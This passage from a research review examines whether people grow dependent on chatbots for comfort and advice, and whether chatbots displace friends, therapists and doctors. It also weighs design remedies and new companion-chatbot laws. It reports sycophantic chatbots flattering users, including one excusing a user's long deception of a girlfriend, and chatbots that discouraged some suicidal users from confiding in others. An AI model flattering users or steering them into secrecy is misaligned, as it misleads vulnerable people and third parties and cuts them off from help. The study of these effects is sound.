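A better trial would recruit people who do not yet use a chatbot for comfort and are going through a difficult period, such as the months after a break-up. The researchers would assign each person to use an ordinary chatbot, use a chatbot that helps them practise rethinking problems and making plans, or keep a daily journal for six months. They would record which strategy people used in each conversation, to distinguish someone who asked for reassurance 40 times from someone who worked through 40 different problems.

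Everyone would then go without their chatbot or journal for two weeks, as agreed at the start. Some sadness in the first few days would be normal, since people miss most things they enjoy. The main test would be how well people handled ordinary setbacks by the second week. If the chatbot group coped as well as the journal group, they would be attached but not impaired. If they coped worse than the journal group, and worse than they had before the trial, that would be good evidence of harmful dependence. If they coped better, they would have learned something lasting from the chatbot.

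If 5% of the journal group and 8% of the chatbot group were coping badly at that point, about 1,060 people in each group would have to finish the trial for it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would also have to exclude people at risk of suicide, who are among the users people worry about most, because a sudden loss of support could be dangerous for them.

A second trial could test people who already depend on a chatbot, by adapting the method of Zhao and colleagues for people who use one daily for emotional support. Before assigning anyone, the researchers would ask how much money each person would need to give it up for two weeks. That price would measure how much they want the chatbot, and the researchers could pay more to include people who would refuse $40. If those who demanded the most were also the most distressed without the chatbot, but were less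 lonely by the end, they would fit the pattern critics fear, in which people strongly want a chatbot that isn't helping them.

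## Do people turn to chatbots instead of other people and professionals?

Someone can grow attached to a chatbot and still phone friends or see a doctor as often as before. Many people now take personal and medical problems to chatbots. Trials show that a few conversations can change whom people say they would turn to next, but very few studies have checked whom they actually turned to.

### Replace, delay, add or lead

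Suppose a woman starts having panic attacks and talks to a chatbot about them most nights. There are four ways her chatbot use could affect whether she gets professional help.

| Effect of the chatbot | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces help | Sees a doctor in March | Never sees a doctor |
| Delays help | Sees a doctor in March | Sees a doctor in September |
| Adds to help | Sees a doctor in March | Sees a doctor in March and uses the chatbot between appointments |
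| Leads to help | Never sees a doctor | Sees a doctor in March |

A survey in June would record the first two cases as a chatbot user who has not seen a doctor, and the last two as a chatbot user who has. Only an estimate of what she would have done without the chatbot can tell the cases in each pair apart. If she would never have seen a doctor either way, the chatbot has not displaced a visit.

Using a chatbot in place of a person can be harmless. Someone who asks a chatbot about a cold instead of seeing a doctor leaves an appointment free for somebody else. The substitution does harm when the problem calls for something only a person can give, such as a physical examination or the frank opinion of a friend who knows both sides of a quarrel.

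### How many people use chatbots this way

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. In November 2025, 19.2% said they had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About as many (19.8%) had received counselling from a professional. Of those who had used a chatbot, 63% had told nobody about it, though they may still have discussed the problem itself with a parent or friend, or may have kept that private too.

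Young people who used chatbots for their mental health were often in touch with professionals too. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, the journal version of the RAND study, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) found that those who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for it. This is some evidence that chatbots don't mostly replace doctors. But people with more serious troubles probably seek more help of every kind, which could hide cases where a chatbot did replace a doctor.

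*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, by Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, found higher use among adults. They surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025, and 35% said they used AI for mental health concerns at least one day in a typical week. The researchers classed 5.5% as heavy users, for example because they did so every day. The sample came from a commercial online panel, whose members may be keener on technology than most people, so these figures may be too high for the country as a whole.

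Even in this sample, more participants turned to family and friends than to AI. When Ueda and colleagues asked them to name up to three sources they usually turned to, 60% chose family and 58% chose friends, while 19% chose general AI tools and 6% chose mental health chatbots.

The most recent figures for adults come from *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026). Nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health, as had almost half of users with severe psychological distress. These figures cover only AI users, so the shares of all adults would be lower.

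Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that 39% of Americans thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, while 19% thought the opposite. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older people do, yet 49% of them thought chatbots did more to hurt than help.

### Seeing a therapist less often

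The full results of the survey by Ueda and colleagues are less clear evidence that AI is replacing professionals than the 28% figure mentioned earlier suggests. Of the 511 people questioned, all of whom used AI for their mental health and had seen a professional at some point, 28% said they relied less on professionals after they began using AI.

| How often they see a professional since starting to use AI | Less | About the same | More |
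|---|---|---|---|
| Currently seeing one (172 people) | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past (339 people) | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Everyone (511 people) | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |

Of the 145 people who said "less", 118 were no longer in treatment. Anyone whose therapy ended after they started using AI could truthfully give that answer, even if it ended because they had recovered or lost their insurance. Among people still seeing a professional, more said their visits had increased than decreased. A difficult period could have led them both to use AI and to see a professional more often, so this doesn't show that AI led them to seek help.

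About half of the heavy users (42 of 83) said they saw professionals less often, compared with 24% of lighter users. Heavy users were also the only group that rated AI support for general mental health concerns as highly as human counselling. If chatbots are replacing therapists, it is probably happening most in this group. But people who lose a therapist may become heavy users as a result, and the survey relied on respondents' memory rather than appointment records.

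### Whom people would ask for advice

The experiments most relevant to friends and family are by Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran five main studies of sycophancy with 3,075 people.

In the first study, 228 people reported what they wanted when they needed advice. They wanted much more understanding (*d* = 0.77) and validation (*d* = 0.64) from someone close to them than from AI, but about the same amount of information from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher on understanding (*d* = 0.54) and validation (*d* = 0.73), the two things people mainly want from those close to them.

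In the third study, 592 people named a friend, relative or partner they would normally consult, then talked to one of the two chatbots. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). People who feel this way may never contact the person they named, but the researchers did not follow up to check who did.

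The fourth study was the three-week trial whose results on belief were covered earlier. Each week, people in the chatbot groups rated how inclined they were to ask their chatbot for personal advice, and how inclined they were to ask close friends and family. The gap between these ratings was 0.37 points narrower on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). By the end, people using the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from those close to them.

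Using a flattering chatbot for three weeks also seems to have made people slightly less satisfied with their real social contact. They rated it 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 among people with the neutral chatbot (*d* = 0.20). They did not spend detectably less time with others (*d* = −0.03).

The researchers think that the chatbot changed people's standard of comparison. A friend who interrupts or misses the point may be more disappointing after a chatbot that never does. People felt better understood by other humans than by the chatbot by 0.56 points with the neutral version, but by only 0.13 points with the sycophantic version. These results fit the explanation, but the researchers did not directly control how understood people felt, so other differences between the chatbots could be responsible.

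The group without AI filled in surveys only at the beginning and end of the trial, not weekly, so the weekly ratings of social contact can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The effects are also small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They had picked topics on which uncritical support could be harmful, so an ordinary mix of conversations might have less effect. But the main effects were no stronger among people with weak social networks, so having good friends did not obviously protect people.

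In the fifth study, 500 new participants each talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Each conversation had only three turns, so the choice reflects a first impression.

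First impressions of a chatbot may not last. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's enjoyment of the warm chatbots fell over a month. Their sense of being understood also fell, whereas in this trial it rose over three weeks, most steeply with the sycophantic chatbot. The trials used different models and conversations, and nobody has tested which difference explains the conflicting results.

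### Trying a chatbot and choosing it again

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether talking to a chatbot affects whom people choose to talk to next. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or with another participant, a stranger. About two-thirds chose the chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other.

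Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to a chatbot said they would choose a chatbot over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that people are more likely to choose what they have already tried.

Most of this gap seems to come from the five-minute conversations with a kind stranger. In that group, the share who preferred a chatbot fell from 62.2% before the conversation to 45.5% after it. Among people who talked to a chatbot for five minutes, the share rose by only 2.4 percentage points, from 67.7%. These comparisons are approximate because the wording of the question changed slightly.

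A likely reason is that people had expected the stranger to judge them. Before the conversation, participants thought a person would be more judgemental than a chatbot (*d* = 0.71). Those who then talked to a person found them much less judgemental than expected (*d* = 1.02). Someone who always confides in a chatbot doesn't find this out. However, people who had asked for a human got less emotional support than they had hoped for.

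A chatbot was also a poor substitute for people who wanted to talk to a person. Participants rated the chatbot clearly above a human on empathy and enjoyment only if they had chosen it, although its replies were about equally empathetic whether or not they had. All these comparisons are with strangers, but people in trouble more often have to choose between a chatbot and a friend, a partner or a therapist.

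The same paper also reports a further analysis of the 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI, so these participants are not a separate sample. At the start and end of the trial, they said whether they would choose a chatbot, a person or both to talk to about personal issues.

| Assigned topic | Would choose a chatbot | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
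| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjustment for initial preferences, people assigned personal topics had about three times the odds of choosing a chatbot at the end of the study as people assigned non-personal topics (odds ratio 3.03). Their odds of choosing a person were about 44% lower (odds ratio 0.56). Everyone used ChatGPT daily, so familiarity with it can't explain the difference.

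In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that many people get comfort from a chatbot without deciding to seek it. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is for, and gets a sympathetic reply. The results for the group who could talk about anything fit this account. Only about 10% of their conversations were for emotional support, but their interest in discussing personal issues with a chatbot rose almost as much as it did in the group assigned personal topics.

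There is reason for caution about the size of the shift, because the groups differed at the start and many participants dropped out. At the start, 31.6% of one group and 20.2% of another would have chosen a chatbot, a gap that random assignment would rarely produce in groups this large. Dropout may have contributed to the gap, since the analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled.

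The shift also did not show up in behaviour. Fang and colleagues found that the assigned topic had no significant effect on how much participants socialised. A month may be too short for a changed preference to affect people's social lives, or people may see their friends as often as before but tell them less.

### People with suicidal thoughts

Turning to a chatbot instead of other people or professionals is most dangerous for people at risk of suicide. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, November 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for support. Of these, 51.5% had wished they were dead or thought about killing themselves in the past year.

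Most of them (71%) had professional help, through therapy, psychiatric medication or both. When asked why they had used AI, 62% said they did not want to burden or worry another person, and 53% feared being judged or misunderstood. Fewer said they could not afford professional help (31%) or could not get it soon enough (29%). About a fifth feared what might happen if they told a professional. One person in this group was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could have watched him if the participant had gone into hospital.

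Only 40% said they had no one they trusted to talk to. Some of the others had people they could have told but chose a chatbot to avoid burdening them. Without the chatbot, they might have talked to a friend or told no one.

The researchers also asked people how often chatbots had behaved in certain ways over the past year. The table shows how many had experienced each behaviour, even if only rarely.

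| Chatbot's behaviour | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Suggested professional or crisis support | 89.1% |
| Suggested contacting a friend, relative, peer or community group | 85.1% |
| Encouraged them to keep talking to the chatbot | 77.2% |
| Discouraged them from talking to others, or suggested secrecy | 14.4% |

Chatbots therefore directed far more of these users towards other help than away from it. But the table counts people rather than conversations, so a person who got one referral all year counts the same as one who got a referral every week. The last row represents 29 people, and even one such reply could be dangerous for someone who is suicidal.

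It is less clear whether the suggestions worked. People whose chatbots more often suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to say that they had contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). People who were already willing to call a friend may have mentioned that friend to the chatbot, so the first result doesn't prove that the suggestions led people to make contact.

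Referrals may also be least suited to the people at highest risk. Study participants ranked possible replies to someone who tells a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide. Those with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly favoured replies that referred the person to crisis resources or a human over replies that continued the conversation. This preference almost disappeared among participants with two or more signs of high risk.

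Many participants in the study by Varadarajan and colleagues thought that chatbots both added to other help and replaced it. One who had therapy twice a week used AI beforehand to work out the main problem, which saved time in the session. But 56% of the people in care and 81% of those not in care agreed that AI replaced some support they would otherwise have sought. For 16% of the sample, AI was the only source of mental health support, and 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 48% of the rest. The researchers say they cannot tell whether AI displaced other support for these people or filled a gap.

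Survey respondents with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit from chatbots as other respondents did, but more reliance (*d* = 0.47) and more harmful replies (*d* = 0.57), such as encouragement of harmful behaviour. The survey can't show whether chatbots gave them worse replies to similar messages or whether they raised more dangerous subjects.

### Deciding whether to see a doctor

The same question applies to physical illness. According to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), a February poll by KFF, a health research organisation, found that about 80% of American adults had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year, and about 30% from AI. So at least about a third of the AI users also consulted a professional, and all of them may have.

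HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) gives some of people's reasons for doing so, from a West Health and Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults. More than half said they used AI to supplement their care, before or after seeing a doctor. Among recent users, 27% did not want to pay for a visit and 14% could not pay for one. The chatbot could have replaced a visit for the first group, but those who could not pay might not have seen a doctor anyway.

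A quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited in Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis*. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports from the same survey that some people also use them to learn more about what a doctor has told them. Nearly all users in the survey found the information helpful, though this doesn't show that they chose the right care.

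In a trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, 1,298 people read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and where to seek care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some were assigned a chatbot, and the rest used any source they liked. The chatbots alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the group without an assigned chatbot. A better answer from a chatbot therefore does not guarantee a better decision by the patient, who may leave out a symptom or overlook the advice.

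The advice itself can also delay care. In early 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health on written cases. In about half of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than doctors judged necessary, although it recognised classic emergencies such as strokes. Both studies used invented patients and older models, so neither shows how often people now stay at home when they should go to hospital.

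### Asking classmates and teachers

Students who get stuck can now ask a chatbot instead of a classmate or teacher. Irene Hou and colleagues interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities. The students described classmates who answered questions by telling them to ask ChatGPT, and some felt more isolated as a result. The interviews show how chatbots can replace help from other people, but 17 students from one subject are too few to show how common this is.

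Records of online behaviour are stronger evidence. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Programmers were asking strangers for help less often and probably lost little, since a chatbot answers at once. The students may have lost more, because people often make friends by asking each other for help.

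### What people did rather than what they said

Most of the evidence on friends, family and professionals comes from what people say they prefer or remember doing, and none of the surveys above checked appointment records. Two randomised studies described earlier come closer to measuring real contact, and they suggest opposite effects. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks saw more people in person, which suggests that ordinary use displaces some contact. In the experiment by Dunn and colleagues, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it.

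Both results could be true of the same person. Someone might spend an evening with ChatGPT instead of at a friend's house, then use it the next day to work out how to apologise to a sister. Neither study looked at professional help, so it remains plausible that people, especially heavy users, turn to chatbots instead of therapists and doctors, but nobody has shown how often this happens.

### Counting calls and appointments

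A trial could settle much of this by following people who have a new problem, such as several weeks of low mood, and have not yet sought help for it. Researchers would randomly assign them to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that helps them plan how to approach a person, or no chatbot. With participants' consent, the researchers would collect appointment records and logs of calls and messages for a year, without reading the contents. At the start, clinicians who did not know the assignments would judge who needed professional care.

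Comparing how many people had seen a professional after three months and after a year would show whether the chatbot delayed professional help or replaced it. If fewer chatbot users than non-users had seen a professional after three months but the numbers were equal after a year, the chatbot had mainly delayed help. If the gap remained, it had replaced help. If more chatbot users than non-users had seen a professional, it had led people to seek help. If 30% of the group without a chatbot and 25% of the group with an ordinary one saw a professional within six months, the trial would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

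The total number of visits could stay the same even if the chatbot caused harm. It might persuade some people with mild problems to make unnecessary appointments while keeping an equal number of seriously ill people at home. Researchers would therefore have to report the results separately for people who needed care and people who did not, because fewer visits would be harmful in the first group but beneficial in the second.

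Researchers could not ethically keep people in crisis away from help in a trial, but chatbot outages might provide some evidence about whether these people use chatbots instead of crisis lines. Popular chatbots occasionally stop working for a few hours without warning. If crisis lines received more calls and texts during those hours than during the same hours in other weeks, that would suggest some people do. No increase could mean either that few people do or that those who do waited for the chatbot to come back.

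## Can design and rules reduce these effects?

Developers can change a model's training, its answers or the product around it, and lawmakers can set limits on all three. For most of these remedies, researchers have measured only how the model behaves, not whether its users end up better off.

The main exceptions are experiments described earlier. Most compared a warm or validating chatbot with a plainer one, so they also suggest what making a chatbot plainer might achieve.

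| Change to the chatbot | Effect on users |
|---|---|
| Neutral instead of sycophantic (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Leaned slightly more towards asking friends and family for advice (*d* = 0.19), slightly happier with their social contact (*d* = 0.20), no detectable change in time with others |
| Cold instead of warm (Kirk and colleagues) | Six points less separation distress, no detectable change in health |
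| Neutral instead of warm (Yazan and colleagues) | About half the odds of accepting a wrong answer, no significant change in overall accuracy |
| Told to be more cautious (Luettgau and colleagues) | No detectable change in how many people followed the advice |

Even these small benefits may be overstated, because the warm and sycophantic chatbots were probably more effusive than most commercial ones. Some remedies that don't depend on the chatbot's manner have helped more, such as paying people for right answers and telling them immediately when they are wrong, or giving pupils hints instead of answers.

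### Changing what training rewards

Training a model to agree less often does not necessarily improve its judgement. Suppose 100 people describe a quarrel to a chatbot, and 60 of them are in the right. A model that sides with everyone misjudges the 40 who are in the wrong. If training makes it side with a random half, it still endorses 20 of those 40 and criticises 30 people who are in the right, so it misjudges 50. A penalty for agreement helps only if the grader can tell when agreement is warranted. Any test of the trained model also has to include users who are right.

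Developers could also reward long-term benefit by asking users a week later whether the advice had helped, and training on those answers instead of instant ratings. This would catch some harms, such as a message that the user regrets sending. It would miss others, because few people would reply, and someone who still held a false belief would probably still be grateful for the advice that supported it. Good advice could also be rated poorly because a quarrel ended badly anyway. No developer appears to have published a trial showing that such training leaves users better off.

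Companies mostly report tests of their models. After the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat behavioural problems as a reason to stop a launch. In October 2025 it published results on emotional reliance, which it defines as attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. In more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, its automated grader rated 97% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable, compared with 50% for the August version. These figures show that the model's replies moved closer to what OpenAI wanted, but they do not show whether users became less reliant. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

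According to Anthropic, the share of rated conversations with potential for disempowerment rose during 2025, even though its models became less sycophantic.

Specialised training can change a model a lot. The company behind Ash, the emotional-support chatbot described earlier, trained it on more than 900,000 hours of mental health transcripts and on clinicians' comments on its replies. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, 2025) tested Ash on a benchmark in which a language model plays a vulnerable user who wants, for example, reassurance or support for a harmful belief. Ash scored 1.39, where lower is safer, compared with a median of 4.48 for nine widely used models. The test used 90 simulated conversations and no real users.

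### Changing the answer itself

An easier remedy is to change how an answer begins. According to Stanford, Cheng's team found that telling a model to start its reply with the words "wait a minute" makes it more critical. This probably works because a model generates each word based on the ones before it, and people usually write "wait a minute" before an objection. Stanford's article doesn't report the size of the change or any test on users. The instruction could also make a model more critical of people who are in the right.

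A chatbot could also ask a question before giving advice, such as how the user's sister would describe the quarrel. The answer would still come from the user, but it might add facts missing from the first message. No trial seems to have measured how this affects users' disputes either. Researchers have tested the proposed fixes for memory systems only on models, not on users.

Showing which answers are uncertain could help people decide what to check. Suppose a chatbot gets ten of 100 answers wrong and marks 15 as uncertain, including six of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 15 can catch six errors. A notice under every answer that AI makes mistakes doesn't help the user choose which answers to check.

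### Suggesting a person to talk to

The same study of Ash provides the most relevant evidence on encouraging human contact. Hull and colleagues followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year. They divided the conversations into segments of six turns and found that Ash encouraged people to turn to others for support in 7.8% of segments. For example, it asked one user to name the most supportive people they knew and suggested getting in touch. People with more severe depression got more of this encouragement.

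| Average score | Start (299 people) | Six weeks (217) | 12 months (185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived social support | 43.5 | 51.1 | 52.9 |
| Loneliness | 12.0 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| Number of people they could depend on or felt very close to | 1.85 | 2.17 | 2.60 |

The improvements are encouraging, but the study had no control group, and many people would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. About a quarter were also seeing a therapist. Only 35% used Ash in the second half of the year, so the later results come partly from people who had stopped using it. They may have kept good habits that Ash taught them, or their lives may have improved for other reasons.

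The researchers also did not test whether people who got more encouragement to contact others gained more support. Ash offered empathy or validation in 97.1% of segments, so any benefit could have come from those responses instead. Three of the five authors are current or former employees of the company that makes Ash, and the other two have advisor shares or a research grant from the company.

A later study, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), found that users became more satisfied with their relationships during the study. It also cites earlier work in which users made more phone calls to friends and family after using Ash. Changes over time alone can't show how much Ash contributed. A trial could randomly assign users to have the encouragement on or off and count their calls. It would need about 390 people per group to detect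 an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

Encouraging people to contact others could also hurt those who have nobody to contact, because a question about the supportive people in their life may remind them that there are none. Varadarajan and colleagues found that 40% of the people they surveyed were in this position, and that those at high risk of suicide showed little preference for referrals.

Referrals to professionals may also be unwelcome because some users associate professional help with shame or stigma. Stamatis and colleagues asked 258 Ash users who had seen a professional to compare that experience with using Ash. Those who mentioned shame or stigma rated Ash 0.75 points more favourably on a five-point scale than those who did not. If a chatbot keeps sending such people back to what they found hard, they may end the chat and tell nobody. No study appears to have measured how often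 this happens.

One way to reduce the risk is to offer a referral without ending the conversation. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) explains how the app Ash does this. A program flags messages that may indicate a risk of suicide, and a language model checks them. If the model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person, and Ash can continue the conversation. The banner may also appear when someone mentions suicidal thoughts from years ago, which could feel like an overreaction.

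In the year-long study, the system flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, and clinicians agreed with its response in all 76. They found no missed crises in a random sample of 1,200 sessions, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.25%, or roughly 19 sessions across the whole study. The researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts at the start, and they checked the system's responses but not whether anyone called for help.

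### Reminders, tone settings and age limits

Many new laws require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media respectively, argued in an opinion paper in February 2026 that these reminders may be ineffective or harmful. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, they fear that reminders could deepen the distress of already isolated people. Campos-Castillo told The Independent that people confide in chatbots partly because they believe something non-human won't judge or tease them. A reminder may therefore only confirm what these users like about chatbots.

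The paper presents an argument without trial results, but one of Cheng's experiments supports part of that argument because replies influenced people just as much when they believed an AI had written them.

Reminders triggered by long sessions could also miss much of the problem. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots made people more attached with only five to ten minutes of use a day, so a reminder every three hours would never have appeared. The man with five virtual lovers spent about two hours a day with them, so he probably wouldn't have seen one either. Zhao and colleagues found that blocking AI for two weeks slightly reduced loneliness, but a block is very different from a pop-up that users can dismiss.

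A tone setting would let people choose a less warm chatbot. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that this would reduce attachment, but only for those who used the setting, and the most attached users are probably the least likely to use it. Age limits don't rely on users' choices, but few of the experiments covered here included children, so there is little evidence on how much such limits would help them.

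### What the law requires in December 2026

Lawmakers have passed rules faster than researchers can test their effects. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that 12 American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September, but only those in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect. All 12 states require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts.

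The table compares New York's and California's laws and China's national rules. Its sources are the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

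| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Timed reminders | All users, at the start and every three hours | Known minors, every three hours, with advice to take a break | Users who show signs of dependence, every two hours |
| Response to suicidal thoughts | Refer to crisis services | Refer to crisis services and publish the procedure | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
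| Rules on flattery or dependence | None | None | No "excessively catering to users" or inducing dependence |
| Penalties | Up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Fines of up to about $30,000 |

China's rules go furthest. They forbid companies to design a service to replace real social contact, and they ban virtual partners and family members for minors. But they exclude question-answering services and work assistants that do not provide continuing emotional interaction. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, most participants who had used AI for companionship or support had used general assistants, so the rules' reach depends largely on how regulators classify those assistants. California's law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it could cover a general assistant that people also confide in.

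A second, stricter New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law, *S. 9051-B* (New York State Senate, 2026), bans "flattery or sycophancy" towards minors and also bans encouraging them not to seek help from professionals or appropriate adults. It doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, so companies will have to judge how much praise is too much.

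The same law prohibits a chatbot from using personal or health information that a minor gave it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This should prevent a stored suspicion from slanting later answers. On its face, though, the rule would also prevent the chatbot from considering that a 15-year-old had talked about self-harm the day before.

California's next law is named after Adam Raine, whose family sued OpenAI over his suicide. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists time limits and restrictions on memory that only a parent can change, independent audits, and liability for companies that fail to take reasonable steps against excessive flattery and replies that foster reliance. The law also requires companies to tell a parent about a credible threat of imminent self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher,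 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Telling parents could save lives, but it could lead some teenagers to hide suicidal thoughts from the chatbot too.

There appears to be no published evidence of how any of these laws has affected users. From July 2027, companies must report to California how many crisis referrals their chatbots made in the previous year. That number could rise because more users were in danger or because the software became more sensitive, and it doesn't measure whether anyone called a crisis line.

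Laws in nine more states take effect in 2027, and researchers could run a better test by comparing changes in loneliness, calls to crisis lines and visits to professionals in those states with changes in states that have no such law. The rules also differ between states. Oregon's requires chatbots to interrupt conversations, according to Spencer Fane's *Hey Human, Don’t Forget I’m Not a Human* (2026). The comparison would fail if companies made the same changes everywhere to avoid running several versions of their chatbots.

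### Adults who want a warm, agreeable assistant

Many of these remedies assume that users would be better off with something other than what they choose. Adults can spend their evenings with a flattering friend or a sentimental novel without having to prove that it improves their health. A widow who lives alone may likewise want a kind voice that takes her side. A chatbot that keeps steering her towards other people treats her as a patient, even though she knows it's a program, may already have tried the bereavement group, and hasn't asked to be improved.

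The evidence supports this objection. A month of extra warmth did no detectable harm to average health, and sudden changes to Replika and ChatGPT caused distress. A few companies would impose one idea of a good social life on hundreds of millions of people, many of whom disagree with it.

Rules for children can affect adults too. Under New York's new law, a company must treat users as minors until it has checked their age, and it can't just take their word that they are adults. An adult who refuses the check could lose both the chatbot's flattery and its memory. But the law requires at least one age-check method that keeps users anonymous to the company or doesn't rely on official identification.

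One reply is that people choose badly after a single session. On this view, the more than half who picked the sycophantic chatbot after a few messages chose badly. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warm chatbots more engaging at first, but most of that difference later disappeared. People also misjudge the alternatives. Shi and colleagues found that participants expected strangers to be more judgemental than the strangers actually were.

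This reply supports giving people more experience and asking them again, but it does not justify overruling them. The warm chatbots were still slightly ahead after a month, so the first impression was exaggerated rather than wrong. The case for stepping in is stronger for the 23% of participants who liked the chatbot less over time but missed it more, because they might not choose to keep using it if they thought it over. However, the trial did not show that they wanted to stop.

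The autonomy objection is also much stronger for warmth than for unwarranted agreement. Someone who asks for a kind voice has not asked for false information, and often can't tell when they are getting it. Stanford reports that participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective. One reason may be that the chatbots rarely stated outright that the user was right. When one user admitted deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model replied in academic language that this seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Some of the harm from that advice falls on the girlfriend, who had no say in the chatbot's settings.

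A reasonable compromise would be to let adults choose the model's tone but require the same standard of accuracy at every setting. This may be difficult, because when Kirk and colleagues made their model warmer, it also became more sycophantic. But Kelley and Riedl found that personalised advice could be more comforting and still question the user's account, so warmth doesn't have to come with sycophancy. Developers would need to test each setting separately.

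A trial could also test how reliable people's first choice of chatbot is. About 600 adults would try two equally accurate chatbots, one warm and one plain, for one session each and say which they preferred. They would then use each for a month, in random order, and choose again. If nearly everyone who first chose the warm chatbot chose it again, there would be little reason to steer them away from it. If half of them switched, developers should stop treating first impressions as evidence of what users want, and should ask users again after a month.
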